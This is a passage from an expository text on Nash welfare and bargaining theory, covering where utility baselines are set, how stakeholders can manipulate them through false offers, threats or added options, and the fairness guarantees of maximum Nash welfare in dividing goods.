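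Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, use the best alternative as well as the worst, rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them up. With the alternatives (1, 9), (4, 4) and (0, 0), the rescaled sums are 1.25 for the unequal outcome and 1.44 for the equal one. If we add (20, 0), A's range becomes five times as wide, and the sums become 1.05 and 0.64. The unequal outcome now ranks higher, whereas the product with zeros at the worst alternatives still favours (4, 4). The product is therefore more suitable when it is hard to know the best each person could get, for example because nobody knows how much there will be to divide.

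If the worst alternatives are the uncertain ones, we can put each person's zero at her best alternative. No one can then score above zero, and the outcome with the smallest product of shortfalls ranks highest. This changes how randomizing ranks. With zeros at the worst alternatives, (4, 10) and (10, 4) each have a product of 40, and a coin toss between them is better, at 7 × 7 = 49. If we move the zeros to the best alternatives, both outcomes have a product of shortfalls of 0, and the coin toss is worse, at 3 × 3 = 9. Any outcome that gives one person her favourite alternative gets the best possible score, however badly everyone else does. When A and B share control of a policy, this version ranks the equal split last.

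Vartiainen proposes choosing the reference point together with the solution. For two people, his method looks for an outcome s and a reference outcome r, with neither person worse off at s than at r, that maximize

$$
(s_1 - r_1)(s_2 - r_2)
$$

He proves that only this method satisfies versions of Nash's conditions adapted to pairs of outcomes. One condition is that when someone's utilities change from u to au + b, her utilities in both s and r change that way too. He suggests imagining negotiators who narrow their options until only s and r are left and the choice is obvious.

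There is exactly one such pair if the set of possible utilities has no straight edges, but Ruth and Sam have many. Their efficient agreements (4, 10), (7, 7) and (10, 4) give each of them a gain of 4 over the reference outcomes (0, 6), (3, 3) and (6, 0), respectively, and no pair has a product of gains above 16. The method therefore does not settle their original dispute. Vartiainen also discusses earlier work by Conley, McLean and Wilkie in which the reference point may depend on the set of options in any scale-invariant way. Each way leads to its own solution, so scale invariance does not determine where the zero belongs.

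### Zero and negative utilities

If one person cannot rise above her baseline, the product of everyone's gains is zero, whether the others gain 1 each or 1,000 each. We can leave her out of the product, but that doesn't help when we have to decide who should be left at zero. If two people need the only dose of a drug, giving it to either leaves the other at zero. Throwing it away leaves both at zero, so all three outcomes have a product of zero.

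A repair that adds a small constant to every reported utility before multiplying destroys scale invariance if the constant stays the same when people change their units. Suppose A and B share control as before and the constant is 1. With honest reports, (x + 1)(2 − x) peaks at x = 1/2. If A reports 10x, (10x + 1)(2 − x) peaks at x = 0.95. With a constant of 0.01, A cannot gain more than half a percentage point by exaggerating, as long as B's reports run from 0 to 1. But if B uses small units and honestly reports (1 − x)/1000, A gets everything.

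Negative utilities cause a worse problem. The outcome (−1, 5) has a product of −5, and raising B's utility to 9 lowers the product to −9. No other formula can fix this without giving up another desirable property. In *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, Weymark and Tsui (1997) studied continuous, scale-invariant rankings that place an outcome higher when it is better for everyone. They showed that once utilities can be negative, any such ranking must follow the utility of a single person, a dictator. Nebel (2023) gives a simpler proof in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*.

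Comparing (−1, 1) with (0, 0) shows how a dictator arises. Rescaling can turn −1 into any negative number and 1 into any positive number, but it leaves (0, 0) unchanged. So if (−1, 1) ranks above (0, 0), then (−1000, 0.001) does too, and if it ranks below, so does (−0.001, 1000). They cannot tie, because then (−2, 1) and (−1, 2) would both tie with (0, 0) and therefore with each other, although (−1, 2) is better for both people. Either way, one person's utility settles the comparison, no matter how much the other has at stake. *Nash social welfare orderings* avoids dictatorship by allowing the ranking to be discontinuous where somebody's utility changes sign.

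When one person's utility is zero, the Nash product does not change if someone else's utility rises. The outcomes (0, 1) and (0, 2) both have a product of zero, although B is better off in the second and A is no worse off. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* proves that no continuous, scale-invariant ranking can place every such improvement higher unless all utilities are strictly positive.

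With two people, A and B, if (0, 2) ranks above (0, 1), then continuity places it above (k, 1) for some tiny positive k. Multiplying A's utilities by 3/k then places it above (3, 1), since her zero stays at zero. By the same argument with the roles swapped, (2, 0) ranks above (1, 3). But (3, 1) is better for both people than (2, 0), and (1, 3) is better for both than (0, 2), so the ranking contains a cycle.

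### Small gains near zero

Even when all utilities are strictly positive, a person whose utility is close to zero can have an enormous influence on the outcome. In *Bentham or Nash?*, Ng (1981) questions Nash welfare because a tiny change for a very badly off person, perhaps one she can hardly perceive, might outweigh enormous changes for others. Suppose A's utility rises from 0.001 to 0.003 while B's falls from 1,000 to 400. The product rises from 1 to 1.2. If there were ten people in B's position, raising A's utility from 0.001 to 1.1 would justify halving the utility of all ten.

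A defender of Nash welfare can reply that these numbers have no common unit. If we multiply A's utilities by a million, her gain is from 1,000 to 3,000 and no longer looks tiny. But rescaling her utilities doesn't change whether A can perceive the gain, and Ng uses perception to supply the common unit. Following Francis Edgeworth, he argues that the smallest change each person can notice should count equally. This leads him to an unweighted sum of welfare, for which the position of zero is irrelevant.

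Ng also defends adding up welfare using John Harsanyi's argument from rational choice under risk. If the ranking is linear in each person's welfare, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either one, so tossing a coin would be no better for Ruth and Sam than adopting (4, 10) outright. Peter Diamond had objected that a coin toss can be fairer than simply favouring one person, but Ng rejects the counterexample.

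The reply from bargaining is stronger. If zero is the outcome without an agreement, someone near zero need not be badly off. A may be a rich trader who gains almost nothing from the deal. She would risk a two-thirds chance of no deal to get 0.003 instead of 0.001 because she has so little to lose, and this strengthens her bargaining position. But her bargaining strength does not measure how much the extra 0.002 would improve her life, so the reply does not help someone who uses Nash welfare to measure how well off a society is.

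For that purpose, one could choose a baseline so bad that hardly anyone is close to it. If the baseline were a full unit lower for A, her rise from 0.001 to 0.003 would increase the product by only 0.2 percent and would no longer justify B's loss. But lowering the baseline also reduces the priority the ranking gives to people who really are badly off.

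## How a stakeholder can shift the baseline

When A and B share control of a policy, and their zeros are d_A and d_B, the product of their gains is (x − d_A)(1 − x − d_B). If the two zeros add up to less than 1, the product peaks at

$$
x = \frac{1 + d_A - d_B}{2}
$$

or at the nearest possible share if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. So A gains by raising her own zero or by lowering B's.

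How a stakeholder can shift the baseline depends on where the rule gets its zeros. If they come from what people say they could get elsewhere, she can invent an offer. If they come from a known outcome, she can exaggerate how much she would like that outcome. She can also change what would really happen without an agreement. If the zeros come from the list of options, she can change the list.

### Claiming a better outside option

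Suppose neither A nor B could get anything elsewhere. If both report this honestly, their zeros are both set at 0 and each gets half. If A instead claims to have an outside offer worth d, her share becomes (1 + d)/2, so a claim of 0.4 raises it to 0.7 and a claim of 0.9 raises it to 0.95. Her share rises by half of what she claims because the rule first gives her the claimed amount and then splits the rest equally.

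The potential gain is larger in larger groups. If n people share one unit and only A makes a claim, her share is

$$
d + \frac{1 - d}{n}
$$

In a group of ten, A gets 0.1 if she is honest. If she claims 0.5, she gets 0.55. If she claims 0.9, she gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. In a group of n, her share approaches n times her honest share as her claim approaches 1.

Other well-known bargaining rules have the same weakness. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the egalitarian solution, which gives everyone an equal gain over their baseline, also give A (1 + d)/2 here. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, examined how the best-known solutions respond when only one person's disagreement payoff rises. These solutions give that person a higher payoff, a property called disagreement point monotonicity. Van Damme and Lang (2024),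 in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, connect this property with the advice in the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* to improve your best alternative to a deal. That advice is sound when the alternative is real, but the same property also rewards a person who makes a false claim about their alternative if the rule accepts it.

Thomson also considered a stronger requirement, that only the person whose disagreement payoff rises should gain, and found that the solutions do not generally meet it. Suppose a third person, C, wants exactly the policy that A wants. With honest reports, the product x · x · (1 − x) peaks at x = 2/3. If A falsely claims an outside offer worth 0.5, the peak moves to 0.79, and C gains as much as A despite reporting honestly.

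B can make claims too. If both claim 0.4, they are back to half each. But each still gains from claiming more until nothing is left to split, so each person's best claim is whatever the other's claim leaves. Once the claims add up to 1, each person gets exactly what they claimed. If the claims add up to more than 1, no division gives both of them what they say they could get elsewhere, so the talks break down and both get nothing.

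The problem is now the demand game from Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. Any two claims that add up to 1, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1, are an equilibrium, meaning that neither person can do better by changing only their own claim. According to Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Nash dealt with this by letting excessive claims cause a breakdown only with some probability. As that probability approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution.

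To see why uncertainty helps, let h be the probability that the claims succeed, and suppose it falls smoothly as their total rises. Write f_A for what A really could get elsewhere. If she raises her claim by a small amount ε, she gains hε from the cases in which the claims succeed. She also loses about |h′|ε(d_A − f_A), because a breakdown becomes more likely and would cost her the difference between her claim and her real fallback. She stops raising her claim when the two effects balance, which happens when

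$$
d_A - f_A = \frac{h}{|h'|}
$$

The right-hand side is the same for B, so both end up with equal gains over their real fallbacks. This is the Nash solution for the true baselines, and neither had to report a baseline honestly. But the result depends on a real danger of breakdown, and on each person knowing enough about the other's fallback to predict their claim. If A misjudges what B will claim, she may lose everything by asking for a little too much.

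### Exaggerating the value of a known baseline

Sometimes everyone knows what will happen if the talks fail. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff the country will charge on imports from the Union during accession. Without an agreement, the country keeps its old tariff and does not join. A tariff of t, between 0 and 1, is worth t to the country and 1 − t to the Union. If failure is worth 0 to both, the Nash rule sets t at 0.5.

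The country can pretend not to mind staying out, though it cannot invent a different fallback here. If it reports that failure is worth 0.4 to it, the tariff rises to 0.7, which is what A got by inventing an offer worth 0.4. The country's lie is harder to expose, because a letter can prove that an offer exists, but only the country's own choices could show how much it minds staying out. Even those choices would be poor evidence if the country knew how the arbitrator would use them.

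People can also tell this lie by misstating their attitude to risk. Van Damme and Lang imagine two people who must agree on which of them gets a dollar, and can use a lottery to decide. If they fail to agree, each gets only 25 cents. Suppose each really finds 25 cents as good as a 25 percent chance of the dollar. If one of them, A, claims to be more cautious and to find 25 cents as good as a 45 percent chance, the Nash rule raises her chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent.

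Pretending to be cautious can also backfire. In the tariff example, with breakdown worth 0 to both sides, the country could report that a tariff of t is worth the square root of t, which makes it look more risk-averse. The Nash rule then lowers the tariff from 1/2 to 1/3. The two cases differ because breakdown gives the two people a certain 25 cents and an agreement is a gamble, whereas the country's agreements give it a certain tariff and breakdown is its worst outcome. People therefore have to know the structure of the problem to know whether to overstate or understate their caution.

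Using the same baseline for everybody does not remove the problem. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that the Nash rule with a uniform disagreement point is not strategyproof, even when each item being divided is worth either 1 or 0 to each person.

A person can exploit a common baseline by claiming to like more items than she does. Suppose a rule sets five people's chances of receiving five items, with each person getting one item. The common baseline is a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of each item, so its value to a person is 0.2 times the number of items she likes. A and B like only the first item, the other three people like only the second, and nobody likes the rest. With honest reports, A and B each get the first item with probability 0.5. If A claims to like the second item too, her reported baseline doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The rule still gives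 her no chance of the second item, because the three people who like it are barely above their own baselines. To offset her higher baseline, it raises her probability of getting the first item to 0.6.

### Threats

A can also shift the baseline without lying, by changing what would really happen if there were no agreement. In the threat game that Nash introduced in 1953, each party first commits to an action that it will carry out if they fail to agree. The result of those actions is the baseline for the bargaining that follows. When A and B share control, only the difference between their baseline payoffs affects the outcome, so A benefits from lowering her own if she lowers B's by more.

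Suppose that, without an agreement, each stakeholder can either run part of the system or jam it. The last two columns show the shares that the Nash rule would select.

| If the talks fail | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody jams | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Only A jams | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Only B jams | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both jam | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

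Without bargaining, neither would jam, because jamming always lowers the jammer's own fallback. But a commitment to jam raises A's share whatever B does, and once she has made it, B does better by making the same commitment. They then agree on an equal split, and neither carries out the threat. B gets 0.5, less than the 0.6 he would have had without bargaining.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) shows that bargaining from a threat baseline can leave people worse off than an equilibrium without bargaining. He studies cooperation between agents so far apart that they cannot communicate. He thinks coercion should not matter to such agents, because none of them makes explicit threats, but he leaves open which baseline they should use.

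The main weakness of a threat is that it may not be credible. After a breakdown, A would get 0.2 by jamming and 0.3 by not jamming, so B can ignore her threat unless something binds her to carry it out. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) study parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can write contracts. They argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game. They also develop Nash's suggestion about which equilibrium to expect, which gives his original threat solution a firmer basis. An arbitrator therefore cannot dismiss threats as empty when the same people will meet again.

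### Adding options that nobody will choose

Under rules like Sprumont's, which set each person's zero at the worst option available to that person, an option that nobody would choose can change the result. When A and B share control, such a rule initially puts both zeros at 0. Now suppose A adds an option worth 0 to her and −1 to B. Her own zero stays at 0, but B's falls to −1, and the product becomes

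$$
x\left[(1 - x) - (-1)\right] = x(2 - x)
$$

This is largest at x = 1, so A's share rises from half to everything. The new option helps A because B is now 1 unit above his worst option even when he has no control, so he appears to be doing well.

A milder option, worth −0.2 to B, would still raise A's share to 0.6. If the option also hurt A, her own zero would fall and she would gain less. For example, an option worth −0.5 to her and −1 to B would give her 0.75. B can respond by proposing an option that is bad only for A. If it is worth −1 to her, both zeros are at −1 and the shares are equal again, but A can then propose something still worse for B.

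The arithmetic is the same as for threats, because in both cases only the difference between the zeros matters. But here A only needs the right to add the new option to the list of options. She does not need to be able to carry it out by herself, or to convince anyone that she would.

A stakeholder can still do this when the reference point is chosen together with the solution, as Vartiainen proposes. Suppose A and B can also leave the control unused, which is worth 0 to both. Vartiainen's method then picks an equal split, with unused control as the reference outcome. After A adds her option, the largest product of gains comes from giving her all the control and using the new option as the reference, because each of them then gains 1. A doesn't need to misreport anything, so this would work even if everyone's utilities were public.

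### When nobody can check the outside options

If A's fallback is private, one might hope to design a procedure that gives her credit for a good one without tempting her to invent it. van Damme and Lang prove that this is impossible for two people under the following conditions:

- The number of possible agreements is finite, there are at least two, and the two people can also agree on a lottery between them. Both know what every agreement is worth to each of them. Only the value of disagreement is private.
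- Each person's disagreement payoff has finitely many possible values. Both people start from the same probabilities for the combinations of these values, and every combination has a positive probability. The two payoffs may be correlated.
- Whatever these payoffs are, each person prefers disagreement to the other's favourite agreement, and prefers their own favourite to disagreement.
- Both know that disagreement is inefficient, meaning that for every combination of payoffs, some lottery over agreements would be better for both.
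- In a graph of the two people's utilities, the efficient agreements form a straight line.

If honest reporting is an equilibrium of a mechanism and the outcome is efficient with probability 1, a person who knows her own disagreement payoff has the same expected utility from the mechanism whatever that payoff is. In the dollar example, suppose both people prefer a coin toss to 25 cents each and know this about each other. Any such mechanism that treats them alike must then give each an even chance of the dollar, however cautious either of them is.

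The reason is easiest to see when the two disagreement payoffs are statistically independent. An efficient mechanism never ends in disagreement, so a person with a good fallback and a person with a bad one value its possible results the same way. If claiming a good fallback led to a better result on average, both would claim it. The argument also works for more than two people and when the set of efficient agreements does not form a straight line.

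If the fallbacks are correlated, A's own fallback tells her something about B's, so her prospects from the same report can depend on her fallback. But the straight line lets us choose units so that the two utilities always add up to 1, which makes reporting a game where one person's gain is the other's loss. There is then a number v such that A can secure an average of at least v, and B can secure at least 1 − v. A never expects less than v from honesty, whatever her fallback. If she expected more than v with some fallback, her overall average would be above v, and B's would be below the 1 − v he could have secured. So she expects exactly v with every fallback.

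The requirement that every combination be possible also matters. Suppose both people know that exactly one of them has a good fallback. Each can then infer the other's fallback from their own. A mechanism can favour whoever reports the good fallback and let the talks collapse if both report it or neither does. With suitable numbers, both people report honestly and the talks never collapse. If every combination were possible, the talks would sometimes collapse even when both people reported honestly.

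van Damme and Lang also show where the result stops. If the efficient agreements do not form a straight line, it still holds when one of the two people has at most two possible disagreement payoffs, but it can fail when both have three or more. It can also fail for three people whose fallbacks are correlated, or if the mechanism may leave a small chance of breakdown.

When the conditions do hold, a designer who wants honest reports must choose between efficiency and letting outside options affect the outcome. The Nash rule is efficient and responds to the outside options people report as their baselines, so honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium. Requiring that outside options affect the outcome can greatly reduce efficiency. If two people can use money to share the gains from a deal, and their outside options are private and independent, a mechanism that gives them equal expected gains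 leads to disagreement unless both have their worst possible outside option.

### Protecting the baseline

An arbitrator can restrict the baseline in several ways. They can be combined, but the table considers each by itself.

| Baseline | False offers | Exaggerated value | Threats | Added options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome fixed in advance | Stopped | Still possible | Later ones stopped | Later ones stopped |
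| A verified outside option | Stopped | Mostly still possible | Still possible | Stopped |
| One outcome common to all | Stopped | Still possible | Stopped if nobody controls it | Stopped if it does not come from the menu |
| Any baseline independent of the menu | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible | Stopped |

Fixing the disagreement outcome in advance is risky because someone may have a better alternative. Suppose the arbitrator sets both baselines at 0, but A could get 0.7 elsewhere. The rule offers her half, so she leaves, and B gets nothing. An agreement that gave A 0.8 and B 0.2 would have been better for both. Vartiainen observes that work on arbitration typically does not explain why the chosen disagreement point would occur if the parties failed to agree. If it would not, people with better alternatives have no reason to accept the arbitrator's choice.

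A stakeholder's ability to shift the baseline also depends on its date. Nobody can change the baseline if the arbitrator uses last year's arrangement, but if she announces that she will use next month's, everyone has a month to improve their own position or damage someone else's.

When fallbacks are private but never good enough to make anyone reject a particular compromise, fixing that compromise in advance works well. Under the theorem's conditions, no efficient mechanism that gets people to report honestly could make anyone's expected utility depend on their fallback anyway. Van Damme and Lang add that people then don't need to reveal their fallbacks, which helps when that information is sensitive.

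Verification lets real alternatives count, so people with good ones are less likely to walk away. But it also rewards people for creating alternatives they never intend to use. If A can spend 0.1 to obtain a real offer worth 0.4, her share rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a net gain of 0.1. The offer lapses once she and B agree, so the 0.1 she spent is wasted. A threat that A has bound herself to carry out would also pass verification. An arbitrator can check the terms of an offer, but often cannot check how much it is worth to the person who has it.

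A common baseline loses some of this sensitivity to people's real positions because it ignores what each could get alone. But nobody can shift it by inventing a private offer, and if the baseline outcome is beyond everyone's control, nobody can make a useful threat. A policy already in place can serve as this baseline, as can the model that the stakeholders start from in AI training. If the common baseline is the worst state on the menu, A can still shift it by adding her option worth 0 to her and −1 to B. That option ties for the worst for A and is the worst for B, so it becomes the new baseline for both.

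If the baseline depends on the menu, A can still shift it even when a filter removes options that are worse for everyone than some alternative. The filter would exclude A's option, but she could instead propose one worth 1.01 to her and −1 to B. The filter would keep this option because nothing else is as good for her. B's zero would still fall to −1, and the rule would still give A all of the original control. Ignoring options that someone would refuse does not work either, because we can't tell what people would refuse without knowing what they would get by refusing. It is safer to choose a reference outcome before anyone can propose options, and whoever chooses it should have no stake in the result.

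Exaggerating the value of the baseline is the hardest lie to stop. Setting the baseline's value to zero does not prevent it, because A can understate the value of the other outcomes instead. If she reports (x − d)/(1 − d) rather than x, she implies that a share of d is no better than the baseline, and she again gets (1 + d)/2. So even a fixed baseline may allow an n-fold gain if people can report any value for it.

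When people are dividing goods, a rule can prevent them from shifting the baseline, because receiving nothing is an obvious baseline. If people report only a non-negative value for each good, and the rule adds up the values of the goods they receive, nobody can claim that receiving nothing is as good as receiving half of everything. People can still lie about the values, but when the goods are divisible, lying can at most double a person's utility.

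## What maximum Nash welfare guarantees in fair division

When people divide goods and each cares only about her own share, setting everyone's utility from receiving nothing to zero ensures that no utility is negative. Only the units of each person's utility remain arbitrary, and changing them doesn't affect which division maximizes the product.

Maximum Nash welfare (MNW) is the rule that picks the allocation with the largest product of utilities. Most results about it assume additive utilities, as Nash did for Bill and Jack. This means that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods, and half of a divisible good is worth half as much as the whole.

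### Goods that can be split

Suppose A and B are dividing a field and an orchard. A values the field at 80 and the orchard at 20, and B values them at 60 and 40. If A gets a share x of the field and B gets everything else, the product of their utilities is 80x(100 − 60x), which peaks at x = 5/6. A's utility is then 66.7 and B's is 50, and no other division has a higher product.

A market with play money leads to the same division. Each person gets \$1, and the field costs \$1.20 and the orchard \$0.80. A gets 66.7 units of utility per dollar from the field and 25 from the orchard, so she spends her dollar on five sixths of the field. B gets 50 per dollar from either, so he is willing to buy what is left, which costs exactly \$1. Economists call this a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Everyone has the same budget and buys a favourite bundle at the going prices, and everything sells.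 Hal Varian proposed it as a method of fair division in 1974.

Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale had discovered the connection with the product in 1959. Write v_ig for person i's value for good g, and x_ig for the share of it that she receives. Their program is

$$
\text{maximize } \sum_i \log\Big(\sum_g v_{ig}\,x_{ig}\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ig} \le 1 \text{ for each good } g, \quad x_{ig} \ge 0
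$$

Let Uᵢ be person i's utility at the solution. Giving her a little more of good g raises the objective at the rate v_ig/Uᵢ, so each good must go only to people for whom this ratio is highest. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, use this condition to characterize the competitive division. To recover the prices, we set the price of each good equal to its highest ratio. The goods that person i receives then cost her

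$$
\sum_g p_g\,x_{ig} = \sum_g \frac{v_{ig}}{U_i}\,x_{ig} = \frac{U_i}{U_i} = 1
$$

Agent i can't do better with her dollar, because every good g costs at least v_ig/Uᵢ and so gives her at most Uᵢ units of utility per dollar. If she multiplies all her values by ten, Uᵢ also rises tenfold and the prices do not change.

Equal budgets make the division envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers another person's bundle to her own. Anyone who did could have bought that bundle instead. So everyone is at least as well off as with an equal share of every good.

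Some people may get no more than the value of an equal share. B values everything at 100, so an equal share would be worth 50 to him, exactly what he gets, while A gets 16.7 more than the value of her equal share. Bogomolnaia and colleagues compare the competitive division with an egalitarian one, which rescales everyone's value for all the goods to the same total and then equalizes utilities as far as possible. The egalitarian division would give A and B 57.1 each. The competitive division has the advantage that adding more goods never makes anyone worse off, whereas it can under the egalitarian rule.

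The proportional fairness of the Nash optimum also explains why there is no envy. Proportional fairness means that no switch to another allocation makes the percentage gains add up to more than the percentage losses. If we move a small part of B's bundle to A, her percentage gain therefore cannot exceed his percentage loss. Added up over all the parts of his bundle, his losses come to 100 percent, so her gains come to at most 100 percent. This means she values his whole bundle no more than her own, so she does not envy him.

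### Goods that cannot be split

If two people want a single painting, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other. Neither allocation is proportionally fair, because giving the painting to the person with nothing would be an infinite percentage gain for that person. Fair division therefore needs weaker standards for indivisible goods.

In January 2016, one of four brothers who had to divide more than 30 pieces of furniture wrote to Spliddit, a free fair-division website. He had tested its demo with three people and five goods, with everyone valuing every good at 200 points, and asked why it gave one person three goods and the others one each. The algorithm could not avoid envy, so it had used a weaker standard that this lopsided allocation satisfied. Maximum Nash welfare would give two people two goods each and the third person one, because 2 × 2 × 1 is greater than 3 × 1 × 1.

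Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), who tell this story in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, proved that MNW always satisfies two conditions:

- Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1): if one person envies another, removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy.
- Pareto optimality: no other allocation makes somebody better off without making anybody worse off.

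The allocation that puzzled the brother fails EF1. Someone with one good still envies the person with three after we remove one of them.

EF1 is easy to achieve by itself if people take turns picking their favourite remaining good, as in a sports draft. A later picker can envy an earlier one only because of the earlier picker's first pick, since after that she always chooses before the earlier picker's next turn. But a draft gives everyone nearly the same number of goods, and two people might both gain by trading one good for several.

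When everyone can get something, MNW is Pareto optimal because making one person better off at nobody's expense would raise the product. To prove EF1, suppose that MNW gives A a bundle she values at a > 0 and B a bundle he values at b > 0. Suppose A values B's bundle at e and would still envy him whichever single good we removed from it.

Among the goods in B's bundle that A values, choose the one for which B's value is smallest relative to A's. Say it is worth g to A and h to B. Since h/g is no higher than the ratio for B's whole bundle, which is b/e, we have h/b ≤ g/e. And since A's envy survives the removal of this good, a is less than e − g, so a + g is less than e. Therefore

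$$
\frac{h}{b} \;\le\; \frac{g}{e} \;<\; \frac{g}{a+g}
$$

If the good goes to A instead, B keeps a fraction 1 − h/b of his utility, which is more than 1 − g/(a + g) = a/(a + g). So (b − h)(a + g) is greater than ab. Nobody else's utility changes, so the product of everyone's utilities rises, which is impossible if it was already at its maximum.

If no allocation gives everyone positive utility, the product of utilities is zero for every allocation. Caragiannis and colleagues then define MNW as first giving positive utility to as many people as possible, then maximizing the product of those people's utilities. Both guarantees still hold with this tie-breaking rule.

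Maximizing the sum of utilities can violate EF1 even when everyone's values have the same total. Suppose A values three goods at 50, 50 and 0, and B values them at 40, 40 and 20. The sum is largest when A gets the first two goods and B gets the third. B values the third good at 20, but even after one of A's goods is removed, B values the other at 40. Maximizing the sum among only EF1 allocations may give a result that isn't Pareto optimal. Solving the problem for divisible goods and then giving each good to someone who received part of it does not always work either. Caragiannis and colleagues found an example with three people and 31 goods in which every such rounding violates EF1.

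The EF1 guarantee depends on additive utilities. Suppose A and B can each use only two of the goods they receive. A values four goods at 1, 1, 0 and 0, and B values them at 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 1. Giving A the first two goods and B the last two yields the largest product, 2 × 2 = 4. But B values his pair at 2 and either of A's goods at 2.5, so he would still envy A after one good was removed from A's bundle. If having some goods never makes others more useful, MNW still satisfies a weaker version of EF1, which counts only what the envied goods would add to a person's own bundle.

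EF1 also lets us remove the envied person's best good, so a lot of envy can remain. A stricter standard, EFX, requires the envy to disappear whichever good we remove, as long as the envious person values it. Suppose A values three goods at 9, 10 and 11, and B values them at 10, 9 and 11. MNW can give A the second good and B the other two, for a product of 10 × 21 = 210. If we remove the first good, A still envies B for the third. Giving A only the third good would satisfy EFX, but its product is 11 × 19 = 209. According to *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX*, by Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, MNW always satisfies EFX if goods can have at most two different values, but can fail to if they can have three.

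### Maximin shares

EF1 and Pareto optimality together allow some bad outcomes. If A values two goods equally and B values only the second, giving both to A satisfies both conditions. MNW would give the first good to A and the second to B. Caragiannis and colleagues use the maximin share to measure how well a rule treats people beyond EF1. A person's maximin share is the most she could guarantee herself if she had to divide the goods into n bundles and take the one she liked least.

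They prove that with n people MNW gives everyone at least the following fraction of her maximin share:

$$
\frac{2}{1+\sqrt{4n-3}}
$$

This fraction is 0.62 for two people, 1/2 for three and 1/4 for thirteen. EF1 and Pareto optimality alone guarantee only 1/n. The formula is tight, so no larger fraction holds in general. An example adapted from the paper's proof shows how MNW can leave someone with barely half.

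| Good | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 198 | 2 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 198 | 0 | 2 |
| Canoe | 49 | 0 | 1 |

A could divide the goods into three bundles worth 198 each to her: the car, the boat, and everything else. But MNW gives her only the piano, for a product of 100 × 3 × 3 = 900. Taking B's car would nearly triple her utility but cut his to a third, so the product would fall to 298 × 1 × 3 = 894. Taking his bicycle instead would also give 894. B and C care about few goods, so losing one takes away a large fraction of their utility.

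Algorithms designed around the maximin share can always secure at least two thirds of it for everyone. MNW's worst case is lower than that, but seems to be rare. Caragiannis and colleagues ran MNW on 1,281 real problems that people had entered on Spliddit, with 2 to 10 people and 3 to 93 goods. Everyone received a full maximin share in more than 95 percent of the problems.

They also tested a pairwise version, in which a person considers only her own bundle and one other person's, divides the combined goods in two and takes the half she likes less. MNW guarantees about 0.62 of this share for any number of people, and it gave everyone the full share in more than 90 percent of the problems. On both measures, everyone in every problem received at least three quarters of the share. These results depend on the values people reported, which they could have distorted to get more. The groups were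 also mostly small, averaging about three people, and the theoretical guarantee is strongest for small groups. Spliddit adopted MNW in May 2016.

### Why other rules fail

In an example from Eckart and colleagues, two people divide ten identical goods. One values each good at 1, and the other values each at a billion. Maximizing the sum of their values gives everything to the second person, while maximizing the minimum gives the first person nine goods. Maximizing Nash welfare gives each person five. Eckart and colleagues suggest that scale invariance may explain why Nash welfare is the only power mean that is fair.

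Suksompong (2022), in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, considered every rule that maximizes a sum f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ), where f is an increasing, differentiable function. MNW uses the logarithm for f. He proved that no essentially different function guarantees EF1, even when there are only two people and both can get something they value.

The proof uses 2k + 1 goods. The first is worthless to A and worth slightly less than z to B, and each of the others is worth y to A and z to B. The rule must give B the first good. EF1 then requires A and B to get k of the remaining goods each. If A got fewer, she would envy B by more than one good. If she got more, B would envy her by more than one good, because the first good is worth slightly less to B than each of the others.

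So moving one more good from B to A must never increase the sum. A would go from k goods to k + 1, while B would go from almost (k + 1)z to almost kz. As the small difference in the first good's value shrinks to zero, this requires

$$
f\big((k+1)z\big) - f(kz) \;\ge\; f\big((k+1)y\big) - f(ky)
$$

Since y and z can be any positive numbers, we can swap them, so the two sides must be equal. So going from k goods to k + 1 must add the same amount to the sum, however much the recipient values each good. For the logarithm, this amount is log((k + 1)/k). Suksompong shows that only functions of the form a log x + b, where a > 0, meet this requirement for every k, and these all choose the same allocations.

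*Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) drops the assumption that the rule maximizes a sum. It shows that MNW is also the only rule that guarantees EF1 among those that maximize any function of people's utilities that is continuous and strictly increasing when utilities are positive. *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) traces this uniqueness to scale invariance. For rules that maximize a sum, MNW is still the only one that guarantees EF1 even if each person values all the goods equally, so that people differ only in their units. If everyone also uses the same scale, any strictly concave f guarantees EF1.

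*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) proves that no other rule guarantees even a weaker form of EF1, in which removing some fixed number of goods, such as ten, always ends the envy. The result still holds if we require only that each of the n people could reach 1/n of her value for all the goods by adding that many goods to her bundle. With thousands of identical goods, a difference of ten is negligible, so even these weak requirements force an almost equal split. The rule must then rank the equal split at least as high as any other division, whatever units each person's values are measured in.

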